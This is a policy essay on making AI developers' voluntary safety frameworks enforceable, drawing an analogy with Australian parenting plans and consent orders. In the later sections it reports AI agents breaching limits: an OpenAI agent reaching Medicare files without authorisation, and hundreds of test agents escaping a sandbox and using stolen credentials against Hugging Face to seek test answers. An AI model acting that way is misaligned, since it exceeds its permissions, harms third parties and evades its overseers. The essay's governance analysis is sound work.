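# Making voluntary AI safety commitments binding: lessons from Australian parenting plans and consent orders

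## What parenting plans, consent orders and AI safety frameworks are

Most parents who separate in Australia agree between themselves where their children will live and how much time each parent will have with them. They can record their agreement in a parenting plan, which no court will enforce. They can also ask a court to make consent orders, which can have the same wording as a parenting plan but are enforceable because a court has issued them. A parent who breaks consent orders can, in extreme cases, go to prison.

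Many of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety frameworks, which are policies on the severe risks they will test for and what they will do if a model poses them. Most of these commitments are voluntary, like those in a parenting plan. One way to make them binding would be to adapt the process for consent orders, with a regulator in place of the court. The company would write the terms, and the regulator would check them and give them legal force.

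### Parenting plans

Section 63C of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Family Law Act 1975* (2024) defines a parenting plan as a written agreement between a child's parents that both have signed and dated, and that deals with at least one of the subjects listed there. If a parent agreed because of a threat, duress or coercion, the document is not a parenting plan for the purposes of the Act. The plan can otherwise take any form, and the parents do not need to go to court to make it. Grandparents and step-parents can join the agreement, but both parents must still sign it. The compilation of 10 June 2025, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Family Law Act 1975* (2025), keeps the same numbers and headings for the sections on plans and orders.

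The list of subjects covers where the child lives, the time the child spends with other people, who makes the major decisions, how the child keeps in touch with an absent parent, and any other aspect of the child's care, welfare or development.

For typical clauses, the best place to look is a government handbook, the Commonwealth of Australia's *Parenting orders* (2016), which follows an imaginary couple named Karen and John and their children, aged nine and seven. One clause gives John the children during school term from Thursday afternoon to Monday afternoon in one week, and from Wednesday afternoon to Thursday afternoon in the next. Another possible clause would stop either parent from having more than two standard drinks on a day when the children are with them. The handbook drafts these as court orders, but Karen and John could have put the same agreement into a parenting plan, and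 the language is plain enough to serve in either. (The handbook's account of parental responsibility is out of date. Nothing in a clause about Thursdays depends on it.)

Plans can also include processes for resolving disputes and for changing the plan's terms. Section 63DA requires lawyers, family counsellors and other advisers who help parents make a plan to tell them that including both is desirable. A government fact sheet, Family Relationships Online's *Parenting plans*, explains that a child's needs change, for instance when the child starts primary school. Under section 63D, the parties can vary or revoke the plan at any time if they all agree in writing.

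If one parent stops following the plan, the other cannot ask a court to punish the breach. The fact sheet suggests counselling and family dispute resolution, where the parents might repair the agreement or write a new one. If they later go to court, the judge still considers the most recent plan where doing so would be in the child's best interests.

### Consent orders

A parenting order is a court order about a child, and section 64B of the Act sets out what it may cover. The consent orders discussed here are parenting orders whose terms the parties have agreed, though separated couples can also get consent orders about money and property. According to *Children*, guidance from the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia, the parents file an application and the court can make the orders without a hearing. The court does not have to make them, and in deciding it must treat the child's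 best interests as the paramount consideration.

Consent orders have the same effect as any other parenting order, including one made after a trial. Each party must follow them, and once final they can be changed only in limited circumstances. Section 65DA requires the court to state in the order what obligations it creates and what may happen to someone who contravenes it. A parenting plan needs no such warning because breaching it doesn't carry those consequences.

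The list of subjects that an order may cover is almost word for word the list for a plan, but orders are narrower in practice. They generally deal with specific behaviour, such as when a parent collects a child from school. The handbook notes that a court cannot order someone to be tactful or generous, though parents can promise to be both in a plan. Parents who think they may later want orders would do better to write terms that a judge could order and an outsider could check.

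A parenting plan never becomes legally binding, although people often say as shorthand that the court makes it so. Instead, the parents ask the court to make orders in the plan's terms, and they must then obey those orders. This distinction matters for the comparison with AI. According to a note to section 63B, parents who want enforceable arrangements "require court orders", which they can obtain by consent. Parents who have agreed can also get consent orders without first making a plan.

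Before 2004, parents could register a parenting plan in a court, and the parts that dealt with the child's care then took effect as if they were provisions of a parenting order. Under the rules in the Federal Register of Legislation text, which still govern registered plans, parents cannot vary these plans. They can agree to revoke one, but the revocation has no effect until a court registers it, and each party must first have independent legal advice.

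Parliament abolished the registration of parenting plans in an amending Act that received assent on 17 December 2003 (Parliament of Australia, *Family Law Amendment Bill 2003*, 2003). In August 2005, the House Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs' *Report on the Exposure Draft of the Family Law Amendment* noted that parents had not often used registered plans, and that plans needed to be flexible if more people were to take them up. The report gave no figures, so it is weak evidence on why registration failed. Existing registered plans kept their force, but parenting orders lapse when a child turns 18, and any child alive when registration ended had reached that age by the end of 2021, so the care provisions in those plans should all have expired.

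Australian family law has used two methods to give private terms legal force. Under the earlier method, since abolished, a court registered the parents' own document. Under the remaining method, a court issues its own order repeating the parents' terms. A regulator that wanted to bind an AI company could likewise either register the company's framework or issue its own instrument in the same words.

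### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and summarising documents. A model belongs to the frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day, so a company that stops improving its models can drop out of the category.

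An AI safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will manage severe risks as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The report also found that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

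The core of a framework is a conditional promise. The company picks a severe risk, such as that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards. The company tests its models against the threshold and promises that if a model reaches it, certain safeguards will be in place before the work continues. These might include making the model refuse dangerous requests, or tightening security around its weights, the numerical values that a thief would need to run a copy.

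The tests do not always give a clear answer. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they could. A threshold that applies only once a dangerous ability has been proved would have missed these cases. The exact wording of a threshold therefore matters even while it is voluntary, and it would matter a good deal more if a regulator could penalise a company for crossing it.

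### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Two sets of voluntary commitments led up to the current frameworks. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to test their systems before release, protect their model weights, and develop ways for people to tell when content came from an AI. More companies signed up that September. The companies did not commit to writing their own frameworks.

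On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

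The Seoul text also describes what a framework should contain. The company should set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, or other factors such as the setting in which people will use the model. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. Under the most demanding clause, if no safeguard is good enough, the organisations "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

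Some of the commitments in the Seoul text would be easier to enforce than others. The promise to publish a framework by a fixed date is as easy to check as a clause about school pick-ups. The promise to develop models "responsibly" is much harder to check, more like an order that a parent be generous. The clause on stopping development falls somewhere in between. It looks strict, but the company assesses whether the remaining risk is below a threshold that the company itself set. Governments and outside experts may help set the threshold and assess the risk, and companies should explain how, "if at all", these outsiders are involved.

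The signatories also kept the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future". A company that does so has committed to telling the public what changed and why, but it does not need anyone's agreement. The text names no body to investigate a broken promise and sets no penalty for one.

### The parts of the comparison

Seven parts of the Australian arrangement have some counterpart in AI. The pairings below are this report's own, since neither the Family Law Act nor the Seoul text refers to the other field. The right-hand column covers only the Seoul commitments, not the laws that some jurisdictions have since passed.

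| Part | Separated parents in Australia | Frontier developers under the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A parenting plan | A published safety framework |
| Promisor | Two parents, who promise each other | One company, which makes a public promise |
| Beneficiary | The child | The public |
| Endorser | A court, if the parents apply for consent orders | None; a regulator could take this place |
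| Test | The best interests of the child | None |
| Penalty | None for breaking a plan; up to imprisonment for contravening orders | None |
| Change | A plan: written agreement. Orders: a later plan, unless the orders rule this out, or a further court order | The company alone, with public reasons |

The two sides are most alike in the beneficiary row. A child does not sign a parenting plan and the public does not sign a safety framework, so in both cases the people who make the promise might agree on something that suits them but harms someone who did not sign. That is a good reason to have an endorser, and to have it apply a test based on more than the parties' wishes.

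The comparison in the promisor row is a poor fit. Each parent makes promises to another parent, who bargained for the terms, will usually notice a missed weekend and must sign any new version. A developer has no such counterpart. It drafts its promise alone and can revise it without anyone's agreement, and much of what it promises concerns work inside its own offices, where outsiders may never see a breach. The regulator in this scheme would therefore have to do more than the family court does, including some of the bargaining and monitoring that the other parent does.

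## Who makes the promise and why they would ask to be bound

Two parents who apply for consent orders each want something from the other. A frontier developer writes its safety framework alone and can keep it voluntary for as long as the law allows. A scheme that relies on developers to apply for endorsement therefore has to give them a reason to apply.

### What separated parents want from each other

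Under the clause in the government handbook, John has the children for four nights in one week of school term and one night in the next. Because of that clause, Karen might take weekend shifts and John might rent a flat near the school. If John brings the children back a day late, Karen may miss work, and if Karen keeps them at home on one of his nights, John loses time with them that he can't get back. Neither parent can find a replacement for the other, since they share the children.

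Each parent therefore has a reason to want orders against the other. A parenting plan leaves Karen relying on John's goodwill, which may not survive a new partner or a quarrel about money. An order lets her go to court if he stops complying. In return, she has to accept an order against herself, and the same is true for John. But a parent who has the children most of the time, and expects to keep them, may see little benefit in an order to hand them over every second Thursday. Both parents have to consent, so the reluctant one needs some other reason to agree, often the thought of what a judge might do.

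In their classic article on American divorce, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser argued that the law shapes divorce settlements even though most couples settle before a judge decides anything. Each spouse compares an offer with what a court would probably order if the talks failed. Legal rules thus give each spouse a "bargaining endowment", the result that spouse can expect by refusing to settle.

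Suppose Karen and John both expect a judge to give John about five nights a fortnight. John will refuse an offer of two nights, just as Karen will refuse a demand for eight. A trial would be expensive and stressful for both of them for months, so each will give up a little to avoid one, and they will probably settle on four, five or six. Now suppose they think a judge is equally likely to order two nights or eight. The average is still five, but John may accept four if he dreads ending up with two, so an unpredictable court favours the parent who is less worried about the risk.

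Mnookin and Kornhauser also allowed for the parents' own preferences, the cost of bargaining and strategic behaviour such as bluffing, and they pointed out that couples can trade time with the children for money. Their article is theoretical and has little data on how couples bargain. It gives good reason to expect that changing what happens without an agreement will change what people agree to, but it doesn't predict how much a given rule will change a settlement.

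Australian parents learn what a court might do largely from their advisers. Under the Family Law Act, lawyers, family counsellors and family dispute resolution practitioners must tell parents to treat the child's best interests as the paramount consideration. Those who help with a parenting plan must also explain that a court may later take the plan into account. Family dispute resolution is a form of mediation run by an accredited practitioner independent of both parents. A parent who wants a contested parenting order must generally try this first and file a certificate from the practitioner. There are exceptions for urgent cases and family violence, and parents applying for consent orders don't need a certificate.

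All of this assumes that both parents are free to refuse, but a parent who is afraid of the other may sign anything. The Act's exclusion of coerced plans offers limited protection, because parents can write a plan without an adviser who might notice the fear. If they use family dispute resolution, the practitioner must first consider whether each parent can negotiate freely, taking account of any history of violence, the parents' safety and health, and the balance of bargaining power. Coercion does more damage if the parents go on to get orders, because the frightened parent then faces penalties for departing from terms they never freely accepted, and a court that enforced whatever the parents had signed would be helping the coercive parent.

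### Who depends on a frontier developer

A safety framework has no counterparty, but others still depend on the company keeping its word, most obviously the public. People whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack will suffer the consequences of a risk that a developer judged acceptable without consulting them.

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit organisations. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general could therefore bargain with the company on everyone's behalf. This authority comes from OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit and would not cover a developer that had always been an ordinary business.

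Governments also depend on developers, mainly for information. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, gained unauthorised access to a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to The News International's *Australia says OpenAI AI agent hacked government system, but informed months later* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's own account, dates the access to 18 June. It says OpenAI found the access in mid-August, while reviewing its earlier training and evaluation activity, and notified the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox.

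That was 84 days after the event. For the first two months even OpenAI did not know, and for most of the next month only OpenAI did. Karen would know within an hour or so if John failed to bring the children home. California has had similar trouble. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

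A regulator needs the developer's information, but the developer needs little from the regulator unless the law lets the regulator grant or refuse something the developer wants.

Rival developers seem more like the parents, because they depend on one another. Testing and safeguards take time and money, and a company that holds back a model for six weeks to fix a safeguard may lose customers to one that does not. How careful each company can be therefore depends partly on how careful its rivals are. But no developer is a party to another's framework, so a company that loses business because a rival broke its promises cannot hold the rival to them. Rivals can also profit from each other's failures, whereas most parents want their children to do well in both homes.

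The dependence exists, but a safety framework does not turn it into a bargain. In two recent cases, however, a government signed terms with a developer.

### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of shared intentions and usually includes a clause stating that it is not legally binding. On 1 April 2026, Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, signed one with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The Australian Government (2026) published the text.

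Most of the specific undertakings are Anthropic's. The company will explore expanding its presence in Australia and collaborating with local researchers, including on AI safety. It will align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres, and it "intends to take steps towards" benefiting local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure. The two sides intend to hold technical exchanges with safety bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, and to study the economic effects of AI using Anthropic's data. The government takes on very little by itself. The text rules out preferential treatment for Anthropic in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. It contains no capability thresholds and no reference to Anthropic's safety framework.

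Anthropic's announcement was firmer than the signed text. Anthropic (2026) said it would share its findings on the capabilities and risks of new models and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The signed text mentions only "technical exchanges and collaborations" on these subjects, so an official who wanted to hold Anthropic to a joint evaluation would do better to quote the announcement.

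Neither document would help much legally. The memorandum "is not intended to have legal effect", and it commits neither side to any future arrangement. It has no end date and no termination clause, which it hardly needs, since either side can stop cooperating without breaching an obligation. The Australian Government describes arrangements of this type as "non-legally-binding" and is open to making more of them with other companies.

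Briefing papers released under freedom of information law give some idea of why the two sides signed. According to the Australian Government's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), the government wanted to encourage Anthropic to invest in Australia, and Amodei wanted to discuss his views on AI and investment opportunities there. Officials expected the memorandum to work like a "head agreement" that could lead to more detailed deals on subjects such as AI safety.

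The papers also show signs of bargaining. In March a senior official asked Anthropic to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the government's data-centre expectations, and the final text includes a clause recognising them. An agenda for a technical meeting on safety lists "reporting protocols" for a crisis affecting public safety, but the final text includes nothing about them. The papers are heavily redacted, so they can't show everything the government asked for. They do suggest that a second party in the negotiation improves the terms only on the subjects it pushes.

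The memorandum resembles a parenting plan in form more than a safety framework does, because it has two sides, two signatures and a date. Its bigger weakness is its limited coverage, much like that of a parenting plan only one parent has signed. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Wong and Shteyman in *'Better world'* that making Anthropic's models safe would not be enough if those of Google, OpenAI and everyone else were unsafe.

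### The terms California obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2025 it wanted to reorganise its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a business with a public mission written into its charter. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, could have objected. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI and the attorney general signed terms, which the California Department of Justice published as a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

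This memorandum has the same title as the Australian document but reads like a contract. Its terms follow the words "It is therefore agreed", and the signatories declare that they have authority to bind their parties. Both sides accept the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court over any dispute, and the memorandum can end only if both consent in writing. In return, the attorney general "shall not object" to the reorganisation, provided that OpenAI's information was complete and nothing material changes. These terms suggest that the memorandum is binding, but it sets no penalty, so a court that found a breach would have to decide the remedy.

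Some of the terms are too loose to enforce easily. For example, OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens", which almost any measure would seem to satisfy. Other terms are specific. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's control or mission. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

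Under the most important safety term, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee keeps the power to halt a model's release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. But the memorandum does not oblige the committee to use its power. Nor does it adopt OpenAI's thresholds as binding terms, so OpenAI could rewrite its safety framework without breaching any of these clauses.

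Much then depends on the committee, whose chair cannot be a director of the corporation but may sit in on all of its board's meetings. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that all the nonprofit's current board members would also serve on the corporation's board, some only as observers. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence to work well.

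The terms also show signs of unequal information and mixed motives. One clause records that the attorney general is "solely relying" on what OpenAI told his office. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists, among the company's concessions, promises to stay in California and to prioritise safety. A state that wants to keep an employer has something to lose if the talks fail, as the Australian government did when it was seeking investment. A family dispute resolution practitioner has to consider whether one parent is in a weaker bargaining position, but nobody has to do this when a government negotiates with a developer.

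Still, OpenAI accepted court-enforceable obligations because it wanted something the attorney general could obstruct. Anthropic had no comparable need when it signed in Canberra.

### What would make a developer apply

A regulator could try to create that need with a harsher default rule. Parents who cannot agree face a judge who will decide for them, whereas a developer that declines endorsement in a country with no law on the subject can keep using its own framework. The law could instead impose strict default rules on every frontier developer and let a company replace them with its own endorsed terms. Legal scholars call this a penalty default, because it is meant to be unattractive enough that people will bargain their way out of it. The duties that Australia now plans for frontier developers might serve this purpose if an endorsed framework counted as a way of meeting them.

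The rule would have to be clear as well as strict. If nobody can tell what it requires, the companies most willing to take the risk will stay outside the scheme, and those are probably the ones a regulator would most want in it.

Protection from lawsuits is another possible inducement. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary scheme for developers. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that had technical expertise and were independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. In return, certified developers would get a safe harbour from liability in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

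A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier withdrew certification. The commission could also revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection for every developer certified by that body. Ball intends this to stop companies from choosing the most lenient certifier. The safe harbour would not cover harm from a company's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from a test environment. It probably would not have protected OpenAI over the Medicare access.

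Ball's case for the scheme rests on a worry like John's about an unpredictable judge. He argues that, as things stand, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI may end up setting the first real safety standards through individual lawsuits. A company that dislikes that uncertainty might accept audits to escape it. It would accept more if it took the threat of being sued more seriously, so a safe harbour is worth less in a country where such claims rarely succeed.

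Ball also sets out weaker versions of the protection. It could stop at a certain level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Or it could become a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the person suing proves otherwise. Ball concedes that some companies might not join if the presumption replaced the full safe harbour for all claims.

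A regulator could borrow this inducement for endorsement, but it would need adapting, because the certifier writes the standards in Ball's scheme, whereas the developer would write the terms in one modelled on consent orders. The safe harbour also takes away a claim against the developer from people injured by misuse, while parents get their orders without anyone losing a right to sue. Before giving up claims that belong to the public, a regulator should be sure that the framework justifies doing so.

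A more modest offer would be a smaller fine for a developer that breached a general safety duty while following its endorsed framework. Injured people would keep their claims. The discount would attract companies only if the full fine was large and they expected a regulator to impose it. Family law has no such discount. Parents who move from a parenting plan to consent orders risk more punishment, and they accept this because the other parent does too.

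Developers have an equivalent of that last motive. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, according to *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News), although its text allows for lawmakers to write the steps into law later.

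The accord shows that fierce competitors will sign the same promises on the same day. It doesn't show that they would do so if the promises were enforceable, since they gave up little by signing. A regulator could test this by issuing matching instruments that took effect together, each conditional on the others, much as one set of consent orders binds both parents at once. Using a regulator would also reduce a legal risk, because Ball points out that competitors who share safety information directly may breach antitrust law and would need a third party to act as go-between. The remaining difficulty is that a developer in another country may never apply, which would give all the others a reason to hold back.

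### Whether companies would promise less

Even if developers did apply, they might replace strong voluntary promises with weaker binding ones, because a company's lawyers will read a sentence differently once a regulator can enforce it. If a regulator asked a company to put the Seoul clause on stopping development into an enforceable document, the company might offer only "reasonable efforts", or set the threshold so high that no model was likely to reach it.

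George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), argued that states mostly keep their treaties because most treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. This supports the objection, because it suggests that people who expect to be held to their promises choose easy ones. But the three also argued that more ambitious cooperation needs stronger enforcement, so leaving promises voluntary would not solve the problem either.

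The AI agreements do not support the objection that legal force makes companies timid. If it did, the agreements without it should contain the bolder promises. The Seoul text fits that pattern, but the Australian memorandum has no legal force and is the vaguest of the four. The White House accord is also voluntary, and its main steps are about controls, audits and committees. California's terms are the only ones a court can enforce and also the most precise, although they leave OpenAI's thresholds alone. These are only four documents, written for different purposes, and California had leverage that the others lacked. I would draw only one modest inference from them, that a developer's need for the deal affects the terms at least as much as their legal force does.

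Parents also leave out some promises, such as the promise to be tactful, when they apply for consent orders, but they can keep those in a parenting plan alongside the orders. A developer could likewise submit the parts of its framework that an outsider can check and leave the rest as a published voluntary commitment. The regulator would need to compare the submission with the published framework and require the developer to explain publicly why it had softened or left out any promise.

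## What a promise counts for before anyone endorses it

Promises that a developer leaves voluntary still have some legal effect, because a court that cannot enforce a promise can often consider it when deciding another issue.

### How a judge uses a parenting plan

Suppose John stops following the plan, he and Karen cannot repair it, and Karen asks a court for parenting orders. Under section 65DAB of the Family Law Act, as the Queensland Law Handbook (2022) summarises it, the court must consider the terms of the parents' most recent plan if that is in the child's best interests. The text of section 65D on AustLII, an online database of Australian law, lets a court make whatever parenting order it thinks proper, subject to section 65DAB.

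The judge has to consider the terms of the plan, even if neither parent still likes them. A judge who overlooked a relevant plan might have made a legal error that Karen could raise on appeal. In this way the plan is more than "evidence of intent", meaning a record of what the parents once wanted. If Karen produced an old email in which John offered to have the children on Thursdays, it would show what he was thinking when he wrote it, and the judge might find it irrelevant because John has since changed his mind.

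In other ways the plan has less legal effect than people expect. The section doesn't specify how much weight the court should give the terms. It creates no presumption in their favour, so John doesn't have to prove that the court should depart from them, and the judge can order something different once she has properly considered the clause about Thursdays. The section also applies only when a court is making a parenting order, so Karen can't use it to get a remedy for the weekends John has already missed.

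The Act doesn't list facts that make a plan count for more, but the best-interests condition makes some facts hard to ignore. Suppose Karen and John signed their plan eight months ago, the children have kept to the timetable ever since, and John wants to change it because his new partner lives across town. A judge would probably give the plan a good deal of weight, because it describes a routine that the children know and that seems to work.

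The same clause would be close to useless if they had signed it six years ago, when the children were nine and seven, and given up on the timetable after two months. It would have been written for two primary school children, but the older child is now fifteen, has a Saturday job and would rather live with John. The family would also have little experience of living by it.

Section 65DAB doesn't apply if John got Karen's signature by threatening her, since a coerced document isn't a parenting plan. If the pressure was milder, and Karen signed because she was exhausted or because John could afford a lawyer and she couldn't, the plan may well be valid. The judge must then consider it but can discount it.

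A plan can therefore hurt a parent who signs it carelessly. John might agree to one night a fortnight for a few months while he looks for a flat, and then find the judge treating that clause as both parents' latest view of what was right for the children. He would do better to state in the plan that the arrangement is temporary and why.

### When a promise is a misleading statement

No judge has a duty to consider a developer's safety framework when deciding how the developer should behave in future. Such a framework mostly matters legally when someone claims it misled people.

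In Australia the main rule is section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, which prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. A company can breach it without meaning to deceive anyone. The rule probably covers a safety framework that a company publishes alongside its products, although the company could argue that a research policy is not part of its trade.

Statements about the present are the simpler case. A company that says it monitors every test around the clock but does so only on weekdays has said something false. In 2024 the Federal Court ordered Mercer Superannuation, a pension fund manager, to pay a penalty of $11.3 million under the equivalent rules for financial services. Mercer had told members that certain investment options excluded companies involved in carbon-intensive fossil fuels, alcohol and gambling, but the options held shares in companies from all three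 industries. Nothing had obliged Mercer to offer those exclusions, but it broke the rules by telling members about a policy it didn't follow.

A regulator could check Mercer's claim against a list of shareholdings, but to check a claim of close monitoring it would need internal logs, which the company holds.

Most of a safety framework is about the future, and a promise is not false just because the company later breaks it. But section 4 of the Australian Consumer Law treats a company's statement about a future matter, including what it will or won't do, as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for making it. If the company produces no evidence of its grounds, the court treats it as having had none. If it does produce some, the person suing still has to persuade the court that the grounds were not reasonable.

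Take a developer that announces in March that it will not release any model above a certain threshold without outside testing, and then releases one in September. The court would look at what the company had in March. If it had a budget for the testing and a contract with a testing firm, it probably had reasonable grounds, and its change of mind in August doesn't make the March statement misleading. If it had nothing except the announcement, the statement was misleading from the start, and would have been even if the company had later got lucky and kept its word. (Leaving the announcement on its website after August is another matter, and probably misleading in itself.)

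A company therefore fails the test if it promised without a plan for delivering, but passes if it had a plan and later dropped it. This is awkward for AI safety because the second company may be more dangerous, as customers and governments had better reason to believe it. The Seoul signatories stated that their approaches "may evolve", so a company can also say that it promised to follow its framework only until it changed the framework.

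Damages are also a poor fit, because someone who seeks them under the Australian Consumer Law must show that they lost money because of the misleading conduct. A business that bought a chatbot after reading about its safeguards might be able to show this. A hospital that lost its records to somebody else's AI agent probably never read the developer's framework, so it would struggle to show that a false statement in the framework caused the loss. Yet safety frameworks are largely meant to protect third parties like the hospital. A court can grant an injunction without proof of loss, so a regulator is the more likely party to bring such a case.

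American federal law works similarly. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices, and the Commission has used it since the 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of that section, but it can settle for an order and seek penalties if the company breaches the order. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had breached that order. As with a parenting plan, breaking the original privacy promises could lead to such penalties only after an official had put similar terms into an order.

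### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. His office had signed the memorandum on OpenAI's reorganisation about a year earlier.

The suit centres on a July attack on Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The agents reached five customer datasets,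 and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI had made no enforceable promise that this would not happen, so the state relies partly on the company's public statements. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured people that it ran its experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight, and that its safeguards included robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage.

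California says these assurances were misleading. It alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes its usual protections while it trains and experiments with models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the sandbox. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. California also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. That allegation is useful in prosecuting misleading statements because the prosecutor can compare the company's private rules with its public description of them.

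The dispute also concerns how many incidents OpenAI disclosed. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state would need to connect that gap to something OpenAI had said, since staying silent about an incident is not necessarily misleading. That would be easy if OpenAI gave the impression that the 27 were the whole list.

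These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

#### The legal claims

California brings its case under two bodies of state law. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the claims. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state says OpenAI acted fraudulently because it made false or misleading statements about safety and because its agents used impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials to get into other people's systems. It says OpenAI acted unfairly by developing very capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

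The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares. Lawyers have used it against blocked roads and polluted rivers. California argues that the break-ins obstructed people's use of their own property, and that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone in the state with an internet-connected device.

Only the deception claim depends on what OpenAI said. A company that had published nothing about safety could still create a nuisance or act unfairly. Unlike a private plaintiff, an attorney general suing for deception under the Unfair Competition Law need not show that a customer read the assurances and relied on them, only that the statements were likely to deceive the public. The nuisance claim covers harm to third parties that consumer law tends to miss, such as Hugging Face.

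California also has a frontier AI statute, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but the state does not appear to have used it here. The caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provision of the Civil Code, and Vinyas's summary lists no claim under the AI statute. Neither mentions a breach of the 2025 memorandum. So in the first big test of a developer's safety promises in California, the state has relied on general laws about honest business and shared rights.

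#### What California wants and how OpenAI replied

The state wants an injunction against the practices it calls unfair competition and an order that OpenAI abate the nuisance by fixing its cause. It also asks for the return of money or property that OpenAI gained improperly, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and its legal fees. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

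The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its public benefit corporation, the total would be $400,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted a violation for every Californian who saw each misleading statement, the total could reach billions of dollars. The injunction probably matters more in practice, although Vinyas finds it "somewhat underspecified". Garrett Baker, replying to that post, doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant before trial.

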